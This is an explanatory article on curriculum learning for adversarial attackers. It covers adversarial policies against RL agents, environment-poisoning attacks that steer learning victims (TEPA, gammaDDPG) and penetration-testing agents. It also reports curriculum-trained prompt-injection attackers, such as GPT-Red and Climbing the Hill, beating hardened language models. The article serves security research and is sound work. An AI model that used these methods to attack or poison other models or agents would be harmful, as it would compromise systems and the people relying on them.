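# Curriculum learning for training adversarial attackers

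## Learning attackers, target behaviours and curricula

Curriculum learning for training adversarial attackers teaches one learning system, the attacker, to exploit another, the victim, by first giving the attacker an ordered series of easier tasks. The victim is an agent or model that may have finished training or may still be learning. Some attackers only have to make the victim fail. Others must make it perform a specific target behaviour, which is usually harder because far fewer outcomes count as success.

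### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In each state of its environment, the agent takes an action, receives a reward (possibly negative) and moves to a new state. It chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

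*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, uses the example of someone who has just moved to a new neighbourhood and has to find the supermarket. If we extend the example slightly, the state is the street corner where the walker stands, the actions are the streets leading off it, and the reward is 1 on reaching the supermarket and 0 everywhere else.

The walker's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

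$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Take $\gamma = 0.9$. A route that reaches the shop on the tenth step is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, and one that gets there on the sixth is worth $0.9^5$, about 0.59. So a walker who maximises return comes to prefer the short route, although nobody ever said that distance matters.

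The walker first has to find the short route, though. Repeating the ten-step route is safe but will never reveal a better one, so the walker has to spend some time trying unknown streets, which might lead to one. This is the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. A common compromise is to take the best action found so far most of the time and a random one in a small fraction of cases, say 10%.

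The walker, turning at random, will eventually reach the shop in a village but may never reach it in a large city. If every attempt scores 0, the walker can't learn which turns were good. A reward is sparse when it is so rare that most attempts teach the learner nothing. In the extreme case, called a cold start, every early attempt fails and training has no success to reinforce. Researchers use curricula for attackers largely to avoid these two problems.

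In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's parameters. The simplest way to reuse what it has learned is therefore to start training on a new task with the parameters from the old one.

### Why the attacker has to learn too

Someone who can read a victim's network can sometimes compute an attack directly, by working out which small change to the input would most disturb the output. An attacker that can only watch the victim act has no such shortcut. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out formally why reinforcement learning is the natural tool in that case. They start from a two-player game in which the next state depends on both players' actions. Then they freeze the victim's policy $\pi_v$. From the attacker's side the victim's move is now just something that happens, with certain probabilities,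 after its own:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot|s)$$

Here $T$ is the transition function of the two-player game and $T_\alpha$ is the one the attacker faces. The victim is now part of the environment, so the attacker has a one-player problem. The attacker does not know $T_\alpha$, even if it knows the rules of the game perfectly, because $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's hidden policy. It therefore has to learn to act well under unknown dynamics from rewards alone, which is a reinforcement learning problem.

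Gleave and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. They trained the blocker as an attacker, giving it a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, against at least 680 million for the victims, and won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions that disrupted the victim's network. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the victim, the victim won 99% of the time. The attacker learned this strategy from a sparse reward without a curriculum. A curriculum is useful for attacks that are harder to find by chance.

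When the victim is still learning, the attacker's actions alter what it learns, and their effect appears only as the victim updates its policy. Bector, Aradhya and colleagues (2024) remark in *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* that the attacker's task is "no easier than the victim's", which is why researchers generally use machine learning for both attacker and victim.

### Kinds of attack

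Bector and colleagues sort attacks partly by intent. A destructive attack lowers the victim's performance at its own task, as when the walker gets lost. A constructive attack instils a behaviour that the victim would not have learned by itself, such as walking by way of a particular street. They give two reasons why a victim might never learn such a behaviour by itself. The environment may make it impossible, as when the street lies across a river with no bridge, or it may be possible but bad for the victim, like a long detour. Earlier constructive attacks used only target behaviours that were optimal or nearly optimal for the victim once the environment allowed them. Bector and colleagues took on targets that were both ruled out by the environment and bad for the victim.

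A target behaviour usually involves target states, which are situations where the attacker wants the victim to take a particular action. It may also have sub-behaviours that one can train and measure separately, such as getting the walker to cross the new bridge and getting the walker to turn left afterwards.

A training-time attack takes place while the victim is learning, so the victim's policy changes during the attack, whereas a test-time attack targets a fixed policy after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists what an attacker might control during training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. If the victim is trained by reinforcement learning, an attacker can also tamper with the rewards, the observations or the environment.

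Not everyone keeps intent and timing apart. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines training-time attacks as attempts to instil a target policy and test-time attacks as attempts to degrade performance. That is tidy but too narrow. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, happens at test time and yet aims at a quite specific action. (It is not constructive in the sense of Bector and colleagues either, since the model learns nothing from it. But the attacker specifies what it wants just as exactly.)

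Attackers also differ in their access to the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's inner workings, such as its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, it knows little or nothing about them, though it may be able to send the victim inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls anything in between grey-box, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks are more realistic but weaker. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison in which several attack methods all became less effective without inside access. A common workaround is to build a stand-in for the victim and attack that first, but this requires either the original training environment or a supply of the victim's observations and actions. The blocker of Gleave and colleagues was a destructive, test-time, black-box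 attacker. The attackers of Bector and colleagues are constructive, training-time and black-box.

### Why researchers build attackers

The simplest reason to train an attacker is to find weaknesses before someone else does. Bector's doctoral thesis, *Manipulating adaptive processes by constructive training-time attacks* (2024), gives this as its purpose, citing the spread of reinforcement learning into construction, aviation and autonomous driving. Companies now train attackers against their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to discover and patch exploits in a web-browsing agent before criminals use them.

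The other reason is to use the attacks to train more robust systems. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an attacker model that the company trained against a group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. On a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT‑5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, that model failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Systems trained in this way can still be vulnerable to new attackers. When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against one attacker, it learned to resist that attacker, but a new attacker trained in the same way beat it again.

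### Curriculum learning and skill transfer

Animal trainers have long used a form of curriculum learning called shaping, in which they reward an easy behaviour first and then require harder ones. In machine learning, the idea goes back at least to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who in 1993 taught a small network a simple grammar by starting small, a result that later researchers disputed. The name comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which also defined the idea formally. It defines a curriculum as a sequence of training mixtures that starts with mostly easy examples, gradually gives harder ones more weight, and ends with the real task. Each mixture must be more varied than the one before, and no example may lose weight once it has been introduced.

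In one of their experiments, a network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The curriculum started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moved to the full range of shapes. The network generalised best when it spent the first half of its 256 passes through the data on the easy shapes. To test whether it did better only because it had seen more examples, the researchers trained another network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse. This is good evidence that order matters, but it concerns image classifiers, for which all the examples exist before training begins.

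A reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, which changes what a curriculum has to achieve. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) surveys the field and supplies the definitions now in common use. Its most general definition treats a curriculum as a graph of batches of experience, with arrows showing which should come before which. The common simple form is an ordered list of tasks, or stages, $[m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_n]$, that ends with the target task. The definition doesn't require training to keep using earlier material, so a later stage can replace an earlier one entirely. According to the survey, the hard part is ordering the tasks so that the policy learned in one gathers useful experience in the next.

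Their motivating example is Quick Chess, a series of small games that introduces children to chess. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king and a new objective, keeping it alive. Later games add more pieces and use larger boards until the child is playing full chess.

Narvekar and colleagues define curriculum learning as arranging experience so that an agent learns a final task faster or better. This involves creating intermediate tasks, ordering them, and transferring skills, which means reusing in a later stage what the agent learned in an earlier one. Skill transfer is necessary because the stages may differ in their states, actions, rewards or transitions. The most direct form is a warm start, which begins a stage with the parameters from the previous one. An agent can also carry over stored experience, estimates of how good each state is, or fragments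 of a policy. Transfer can also do harm, because a badly chosen early task may leave the agent worse off than having no early task.

Researchers can evaluate a curriculum by the agent's initial performance on the final task, the time it takes to reach a threshold there, or its final performance there. They can include or exclude time spent on the earlier stages, and a curriculum that looks fast without that time may look slow once it is counted. This choice matters less when direct training never succeeds, provided the direct attempt had as much total training as the staged one.

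### What an attacker's curriculum can vary

A curriculum can make an attacker's task easier at the start in three obvious ways. It can set an easier target behaviour, use a weaker victim, or loosen the limits on what the attacker may do. These correspond fairly well to parts of the Markov decision process. Changing the target behaviour changes the reward function. Changing the victim changes the transitions, by Gleave and colleagues' argument, or, where each attempt is a single message, the probability that the message earns a reward. Loosening the limits enlarges the set of actions or reduces the penalty for using them.

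The central approach is to vary the target behaviour across stages. The attacker first learns to produce one sub-behaviour, or to control the victim in a few target states, and takes on the rest later. If the full target is a route with six forced turns, and the attacker is rewarded only when all six are right, an untrained attacker may never receive a reward. It might well get one turn right by luck, so an early stage that rewards a single turn gives it a better chance to learn. Few studies test this directly, and much of the evidence for it comes from experiments with agents that are not attackers.

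The strongest recent evidence comes from varying the target model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt-injection attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust language models, with a warm start at each stage. Against the two hardest models, direct training gave an attack success rate of 0%, while the full curriculum gave 93.8% and 45.0%, counting a test case as a success if any of ten attempts worked. The attacker's goals stayed the same throughout, so the result shows that staging the target models can overcome a cold start but leaves open whether splitting the goal would do the same.

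The limits on the attacker might be a cap on how large a change it can make in one action, or a budget for all its changes together. A curriculum could start with a loose limit and tighten it. Another option is to change the form of the actions. Bector used macro actions, each of which stands for a group or sequence of elementary actions. Together with a compressed description of the victim's states, they made the attacker more efficient in large environments without making its attacks less successful.

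## A worked case: steering a learning agent by changing its environment

Environment poisoning is a training-time attack in which the attacker changes how the environment responds to the victim's actions. In the previous section's example, the attacker might flood one street and repave another, then wait until the walker settles on a new route to the supermarket. The walker still looks for the quickest route and doesn't know anyone is tampering with the streets.

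Researchers have developed this attack over more than a decade, mostly in the same small simulated landscape, so it is fairly easy to see what each new version added. Each environment-poisoning attacker described here trained on its whole target behaviour from the start, without a curriculum, so the results show how far direct training gets and where it stalls.

### Two nested learning loops

The victim in most of these experiments is a simulated traveller that has to cross hilly ground to reach a goal. In the inner loop, it makes repeated trips and improves its route by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the attacker watches what the victim has learned to do, raises or lowers parts of the ground, and lets the victim carry on learning. In the version Bector and colleagues published in 2024, the victim makes 80 trips between changes and the attacker makes at most 15 changes, so a full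 attack lasts about 1,200 trips.

Each loop has its own Markov decision process. The victim's is

$$\langle S, A, T_{u_i}, R_v, q_0, \gamma_v \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of places the victim can be, and $A$ is the set of moves it can make. $R_v$ is its reward function, $q_0$ gives the probability of each starting place, and $\gamma_v$ is its discount factor. $T_{u_i}$ is the transition function after the attacker's $i$-th change, and $T_{u_0}$ is the transition function of the original environment. The attacker affects the victim's problem only by changing the transition function.

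The attacker's process is

$$\langle X, U, F, R, \tau^*, \gamma \rangle$$

A state in $X$ combines the current ground with the victim's current behaviour. The set $U$ contains the changes the attacker may make, $\tau^*$ is the target behaviour, and the reward $R$ measures how close the victim has come to it. The attacker's transition function $F$ gives the probability of each new state after a change.

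Most of the difficulty lies in $F$. Gleave and colleagues' attacker faced a frozen victim, but here the victim's learning process is part of the attacker's environment. To predict the effect of raising one hill, the attacker would have to know how the victim's habits will have changed 80 trips later. That depends on the victim's learning algorithm, what it has learned so far, and chance.

The attack is rather like a curriculum, since the victim trains on a series of tasks, keeps what it has learned each time the environment changes, and is led to a behaviour the attacker chose. Bector and colleagues compare their attack with methods that automatically design training environments to make an agent more capable. They argue that order matters more in an attack. The size of each change is limited, so the attacker has to build up any large change over several steps, and each step has to suit the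 victim's current behaviour.

### From teaching to optimisation

Steering a learner by changing its environment began as a way of teaching. Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues proposed "behaviour cultivation" in 2010, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) recount in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*. A teacher makes small changes to an environment so that a learner that pursues only its own reward behaves as the teacher wishes. The learner doesn't have to cooperate or even know that there is a teacher, and an attacker faces the same mathematical problem as the teacher.

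Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, turned it into an optimisation problem for an attacker who knows the original environment completely. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ better for the victim than any other policy, by a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\hat{P}} \; \lVert \hat{P} - P \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger) \geq \rho(\pi) + \epsilon \;\; \text{for every } \pi \neq \pi_\dagger$$

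$P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the original and altered transition probabilities, the double bars denote the size of the difference between them, and $\rho$ is a policy's average reward per step in the altered environment. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim learns, because any competent learner will eventually find the best policy available.

This formulation has far too many conditions. The target policy has to beat every other policy, and with 16 states and 4 actions there are $4^{16}$ policies, about 4.3 billion. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in exactly one state, and there are only 48 of those in this example.

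Even so, changing transitions turned out to be much harder than changing rewards. The reward version is convex, which roughly means that a search cannot get trapped in a solution that is only locally best, and it always has a solution. The transition version is generally not convex and may have no solution at all. If every action earns the same reward everywhere, for instance, then no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. (The hilly landscape avoids this problem because the victim loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, so slow routes cost more.)

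Rakhsha and colleagues tried both versions on a row of four states in which the victim can move left or right and the attacker wants it to always move right. The reward attack worked at every margin they tried, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. The transition attack became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85. It also took 3.3 seconds to compute, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the reward attack. With 100 states, the transition attack took 157 seconds and the reward attack took 0.8.

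To attack a victim that is still learning, Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker first computes an altered environment, then draws all of the victim's experience from it. The victim strays from the target policy less and less often. If the attacker has altered only the consequences of non-target actions, the average alteration per step also shrinks towards zero, because a victim that has adopted the target policy rarely takes those actions. However, this restriction can require much larger alterations to the environment. An extended version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, which reduces the total alteration needed.

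*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, calls attacks that simulate a different environment in this way "open-loop control", a term from engineering. The attacker makes its plan in advance and sticks to it. That works if it knows the environment exactly and can impose the whole change at once. An attacker that can make only small changes and doesn't fully understand its victim has to react to what the victim does.

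### Attackers that learn

Xu and colleagues built this kind of reactive attacker in 2021. Their method, TEPA, uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker to observe the victim's policy at intervals and respond by changing the ground. The attacker tries to minimise a statistical divergence between the current situation and an ideal one in which the victim follows the target on untouched ground. This divergence falls when the victim moves towards the target and rises when the attacker disturbs the ground.

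By the end of training, the victim took the attacker's chosen action in 95% of the target states. With an earlier method that tampers with the victim's rewards, the figure was 40%. It was 85% with an improved version of that method, which works on the target states one at a time, beginning with those farthest from the victim's starting point.

The jump from 40% to 85% is rare evidence on splitting a target behaviour, but it is hard to interpret. The improved method also froze the victim's estimate for a target state as soon as the victim took the desired action there. This stopped the victim from unlearning the behaviour, so freezing alone might explain much of the gain. The splitting was also a fixed order for dealing with target states within an attack, not a way of training the attacker.

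For the 95% result, the attacker knew the victim's learning algorithm and could read its policy. Xu and colleagues then trained attackers on stand-in victims and tested them on victims with different learning algorithms. All the attackers passed 80% within 3,000 time steps. According to the researchers, this happened because the environment determines which route is best, while the algorithm mostly affects how quickly the victim finds it. The stand-in that explored most worked best. When the attacker also had to infer the victim's policy from its movements, the attack took longer but ended up about as accurate.

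All these attackers still knew exactly how altitude affects movement. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) removed that assumption in *Spiking Pitch Black*. Their attacker sees only the victim's trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions on its trips, and a neural network compresses them into a short code. The attacker's cost at step $i$ is

$$c_i = (1-\omega)\,\Delta(z_i, z^*) + \omega\,\Delta(e_i, e_0)$$

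where $z_i$ is the code for the victim's current trajectories, $z^*$ is the code for the desired ones, $e_i$ describes the altered ground and $e_0$ the original. $\Delta$ stands for a measure of distance, a different one in each term. The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about leaving the ground alone.

In the hilly landscape, this attacker did about as well as TEPA but took 23 hours to train instead of 19. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight $\omega$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker needed about a tenth less change to the ground to control every target state, but training took 800 episodes instead of 300. Gentler attacks are harder to learn, which gives some support to starting an attacker with a loose limit and tightening it later, although each of these attackers trained with a single fixed weight.

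They also attacked deep reinforcement learning agents in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind and tried to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 time steps. The attack needed two to ten wind changes, depending on the victim's learning algorithm. It counted as a success if the codes for the actual and desired trajectories were at least 90% similar. This is weaker evidence than a count of correct actions, because the codes come from the attacker's own network.

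A year later, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked groups of learners in *Poisoning the Well*, where every change to the ground applied to the entire group. When the victims learned independently, an attacker trained on groups of three could make groups of 10 and 20 take the target action in every target state. It did less well when the victims could see one another or learn from one another.

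In the same experiments, accuracy follows a sawtooth pattern over the course of an attack. It drops after each change, because the victims' learned behavior no longer suits the environment, and climbs again as they adapt. The attacker has to choose changes so that each recovery reaches a higher accuracy than the last. An attacker that judged each change by its immediate effect would abandon many useful ones.

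### The 2024 attack, step by step

For their 2024 attack, Bector and colleagues needed a target behavior that was both bad for the victim and impractical in the original environment. They chose a path to the goal three times as long as the shortest one.

The setting is the 3D grid world, which Rabinovich and colleagues introduced in 2010. It is a grid of cells, here four by four, with each cell's altitude as the third dimension. The victim can step north, south, east or west, and the difference in altitude between two neighbouring cells affects the chance that a step between them succeeds. The victim loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. A path that visits no cell twice has at most 15 steps on this grid, and the shortest route has no more than five.

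The victim learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every cell and updates one entry after each step. It picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates, so it explores a lot at first and less as the gaps between its estimates grow. TEPA's original victims mostly took the action with the highest estimate from the beginning. A victim that explores is more realistic, but it is harder for an observer to infer what it has learned from its actions.

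At each step of the attack, the attacker outputs 16 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each cell, and the environment adds them to the altitudes. A hill three units high therefore takes at least three steps to build on level ground. A larger grid needs more numbers, which is partly why this kind of attacker gets harder to train as the environment grows.

To choose those numbers, the attacker needs to know what the victim currently does. It can't look at the victim's table, and it can't simply copy down a recent trip either, because the victim updates its table after every move. Any two moves in a trip may come from slightly different policies. *Poisoning the Well* had already dealt with this problem by keeping a record of the last action that the victim took in each state, with a special symbol for states it never visited:

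$$\tau_{u_i} = \{s_1, a_1;\; s_2, a_2;\; \ldots;\; s_N, a_N\}$$

The latest trip alone would leave out places that the victim often visits but missed that time. A store of many trips would include habits that the victim has since dropped, and the attacker couldn't tell them from choices the victim still makes now and then. The record avoids both problems and shows where the victim never goes. But it doesn't show how often the victim makes each choice. If the victim goes north 60% of the time and east 40%, the record shows only the most recent direction.

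An autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, then compresses the record. The encoder turns the record into a code of five numbers, and the decoder uses that code to predict how likely the victim is to take each action in a given state. Bector and colleagues trained the pair in advance so that the code keeps the information needed to predict the victim's behaviour. The attacker's policy network receives the 16 altitudes and this code, for a total of 21 numbers.

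The attacker also needs a definition of the target. Rabinovich and colleagues had specified a desired action for every state. Bector and colleagues use the partial target policy that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021:

$$\tau^*_{u_i}(s_n) = \begin{cases} a^*_n & \text{if } s_n \in S^* \\ \tau_{u_i}(s_n) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S^*$ is the set of target states, and $a^*_n$ is the action the attacker wants the victim to take in state $s_n$. In every other state, the target is whatever the victim already does, so the attacker can ignore cells irrelevant to the chosen path. It is also easy to define a smaller target, because removing a state from $S^*$ still leaves a complete target behaviour. Bector and colleagues kept $S^*$ the same throughout training.

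Attack accuracy measures how much of the target the victim has adopted:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S^*|} \sum_{n:\, s_n \in S^*} \mathbf{1}\left[\, a^*_n = \arg\max_{a} \pi_{u_i}(a | s_n) \,\right]$$

$|S^*|$ is the number of target states and $\pi_{u_i}$ is the victim's policy after the $i$-th change. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the policy gives the target action a higher probability than any other action in that state, and 0 otherwise. If the target covers 12 states and the victim favours the target action in nine of them, accuracy is 0.75. A state counts in full even if the victim takes the target action only 40% of the time and each of the other three actions 20% of the time. Bector and colleagues therefore also report the average probability of the target actions, which would be 0.4 for such a state.

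High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the victim travels the whole path, because one wrong turn can take it off course even if it behaves well in the other target states.

Attacker effort measures how much the attacker disturbs the ground:

$$\text{effort} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| h^m_{u_i} - h^m_{u_{i-1}} \right|$$

$M$ is the number of cells and $h^m_{u_i}$ is the altitude of cell $m$ after the $i$-th change. If the attacker raises only four of the 16 cells, each by 0.5, its effort for that step is 0.125. Bector and colleagues describe effort as the cumulative change to the environment, but the formula measures only the change from the previous step. An attacker that raises a hill and then flattens it scores effort twice for no net change. An attacker that builds its hills and then stops scores zero from then on, even though the ground still differs from the original. Xu and colleagues'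 2022 measure, the distance from the original ground, would count those hills for as long as they remain.

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues criticise research on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a trained agent misbehave) for relying on training-time attacks that need full access. Bector and colleagues' attacker needs less access, since it never examines the victim's internal workings. But it knows exactly how altitude affects movement, and it can watch every trip and reshape the whole landscape 15 times without anyone intervening.

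### Balancing accuracy and effort with the discount factor

The attacker has two conflicting goals, which TEPA combines in a single divergence. Bector and colleagues object that this divergence cannot properly distinguish an accurate attack with moderate effort from a moderately accurate one with little effort. An alternative, a reward with a weighted term for each goal, counts every deviation separately, even when a change in the ground and a change in behaviour cancel out.

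Their solution is to reward the attacker only for accuracy and to bring effort in through the discount factor. Normally the discount factor is a constant. In their algorithm, γDDPG, it changes with the attacker's state. The algorithm it builds on, DDPG, trains two networks, a policy $\sigma$ that chooses actions and a critic $Q$ that estimates the return they will lead to. After each step, γDDPG moves the critic's estimate towards

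$$y_i = r_i + \gamma_i \, Q(x_i, \sigma(x_i))$$

where $r_i$ is the reward just received, $x_i$ is the new state and $\gamma_i$ is the discount factor for that state. (Slowly updated copies of both networks supply the last term, which keeps training stable.)

To set $\gamma_i$, the algorithm compares two processes, each of which gives the probability of the victim's next state and action:

$$P_i(s', a' | s, a) = T_{u_i}(s' | s, a)\, \pi_{u_i}(a' | s')$$

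$$P^*(s', a' | s, a) = T_{u_0}(s' | s, a)\, \pi^*(a' | s')$$

$P_i$ describes the current situation, with altered ground and the victim's estimated policy. $P^*$ is the attacker's ideal, with the original ground and a victim that always takes the target action in target states. The best-performing version makes $\gamma_i$ proportional to the Wasserstein distance between $P_i$ and $P^*$. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting how much earth moves and how far. Small errors in the attacker's estimate of the victim's policy barely affect the distance. Bector and colleagues rescaled the result to lie between 0.80 and 0.99.

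When the ground is nearly untouched and the victim is close to the target, the discount factor is near 0.80. A reward five steps away then counts for about a third of its value ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the attacker concentrates on what it can achieve from where it is. When the attacker has dug up half the landscape and the victim is still on the wrong path, the factor approaches 0.99. The same reward then keeps about 95% of its value, so the attacker looks further ahead for a solution. Short horizons also help because the attacker can't see inside the victim, and its predictions of the victim's behavior get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

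This argument is informal. The reward contains no penalty for effort, so the method relies on the shorter horizon to keep the attacker near states where it has changed little. The evidence that the shorter horizon does this comes from the experiments.

### What the experiments found

Bector and colleagues first tried five fixed discount factors from 0.80 to 0.99 and found that 0.90 gave the best balance of accuracy and effort. They then compared 0.90 with four adaptive discount factors. Two used the distance described above, one measuring it as a Wasserstein distance and the other as TEPA's divergence. The other two put the target behaviour into both processes, so only the difference in the ground affected the discount factor. They trained each kind of attacker four times with different random seeds. An attack ended after 15 steps, or sooner if accuracy reached 1.

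During training, the fixed factor of 0.90 gave higher accuracy than the adaptive ones. Bector and colleagues then tested the best strategy that each method had found on 20 victims, ten with the same random seed as the victims in training and ten with new seeds. But in all 20 attacks, the strategy with the Wasserstein discount had higher average accuracy and lower average effort than every other strategy. The fixed factor's strategy ended at an accuracy of about 0.65 and was still changing the ground by 0.1 to 0.2 per cell. One of the discounts that depended only on the ground reduced its effort to zero, but its accuracy was only about 0.5.

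The 20 wins out of 20 are clearly not due to luck in the choice of victims. But all 20 attacks used one selected strategy per method, so they show that the winning strategy works well against new victims, not that retraining would rank the methods in the same order. The training results, which cover four runs per method, favoured the fixed factor.

TEPA did worse. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 11,000 training episodes, and Bector and colleagues report that it was still stuck in a local optimum after about 20,000. This comparison rests on a single training run, and another seed might have avoided that optimum. There was only one run because TEPA takes so long to train. One attacker episode can contain 1,200 trips by the victim, so 20,000 episodes can mean 24 million trips.

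The two methods differ in much more than the discount factor. TEPA has a different reward and trains its autoencoder alongside the attacker instead of beforehand. In the tests, one of the adaptive discounts beat TEPA but reached only about the same final accuracy as the fixed factor of 0.90. This suggests that a good part of the improvement over TEPA came from the other changes.

TEPA's failure doesn't look like a cold start, because its divergence gives the attacker a graded score on every attempt, and that score improves when the victim adopts part of the target. The attacker still settled on a poor strategy, so partial credit for a hard target is not always enough. Training on a smaller set of target states first, then continuing with the full set, might have led the attacker to a better strategy, but Bector and colleagues did not try this with either method.

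## Why larger environments, action spaces and behaviours make attacks harder to learn

TEPA got stuck in the 2024 grid attack even though the grid had only 16 cells. Bector's thesis describes the methods behind such attacks as sensitive to the size and nature of the victim's environment. The task can also become harder when the attacker has more actions to choose from, or when the target behaviour demands more of the victim. These three factors often increase together, but they cause different problems, and a curriculum can ease some of those problems much more than others.

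None of the experiments described here tests a curriculum. In some, the attackers faced their whole task at once, and in others the agents were not attackers.

### A larger environment

Suppose the grid grows from 5 by 5 cells to 50 by 50. An attacker that sets one change of altitude per cell now has to output 2,500 numbers at every step instead of 25. The record of the victim's behaviour, with one entry per cell, also grows from 25 entries to 2,500. If the victim has four possible moves and always makes the same move in a given cell, the number of behaviours it could have rises from

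$$4^{25} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15} \quad \text{to} \quad 4^{2500} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{1505}$$

These counts overstate the difficulty, because the attacker doesn't have to search the behaviours one by one. By Rakhsha and colleagues' result, an attacker that knows the environment can check a finished attack against only 75 alternatives on the small grid and 7,500 on the large one. The attacker's neural network would also stay small. With the layer sizes that Bector and colleagues used and a five-number code for the victim's behaviour, it would grow from about 140,000 parameters to 1.9 million.

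The hard part is finding the attack by trial and error. When a grid grows from 5×5 to 50×50 cells, the shortest route from corner to corner grows from 8 steps to 98, and an untrained victim wanders for much longer. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound on how long a random walk takes to reach a given cell. The bound grows with the square of the number of cells, so with 100 times as many cells, the wait could be up to 10,000 times as long.

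The attacker also sees fewer effects of its actions on the large grid. A direct trip passes through 9 of the 25 cells (36%) on the small grid, but 99 of 2,500 (4%) on the large one. Most of the attacker's changes would fall in places where the victim seldom goes, and the attacker would learn nothing from them. Bector and colleagues warn that the behaviour record "can explode" in large environments. Compressing that record still leaves the attacker with all 2,500 altitudes to observe and choose.

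How fast the difficulty grows depends partly on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers that tamper with a victim's rewards in corridors of 3 to 12 states. For attackers that reacted only to the victim's latest move, the number of steps needed to impose the target behaviour grew exponentially with the length of the corridor, because they had to wait for the victim to reach the far states by chance. Other attackers could also see the victim's table of estimates, so they knew which states it had yet to learn about and could lure it to those states. The number of steps they needed grew only in proportion to the length.

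A black-box attacker can't read that table, so it can't rely on the slower growth. These figures also measure how long an attack takes, not how long the attacker takes to learn it. But if an attacker learns by practising, a slow attack makes every practice run longer.

### A larger set of actions

Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses, provides a fairly direct test of how much harder extra actions make an attack to learn. The victim is a computer, not a learning agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to break into 20 virtual machines, each with a different known vulnerability. The agents chose from scanning tools and exploits, which are ready-made attacks on particular vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the agents 100, 500 or 1,000 actions by drawing different numbers of exploits at random from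 a large collection.

An agent earned 1,000 points for breaking into a machine and 100 for finding out something useful about it, and lost 10 for a wrong or illogical action. Zhou and colleagues trained it for 500 episodes of up to 100 steps each and ran every experiment with three random seeds. The agents could learn with all three sets of actions, but with more actions their learning curves levelled off later and training took longer. In a further experiment with 1,000 actions, training from scratch took 4,045 seconds on average, a little over an hour. The researchers attributed the slowdown to the extra exploration and to the heavier computation a larger network needs, so training time alone doesn't show how much harder the search became.

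A rough calculation suggests why the agents slowed down instead of failing. If exactly one action breaks into the machine and the agent picks actions at random, its chance of finding that action in a 100-step episode is 63% with 100 actions available, 18% with 500 and 10% with 1,000. Even with 1,000 actions, it would succeed by luck in about 48 of its 500 episodes, which is enough to learn from.

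Now suppose the break-in takes two particular actions in a row. With 100 actions, an agent choosing at random would find the pair about five times in all of its training. With 1,000 actions, it would have only a 5% chance of finding the pair at all. Adding actions is therefore manageable when a single good choice earns a reward, but it quickly leads to a cold start when the reward depends on a sequence.

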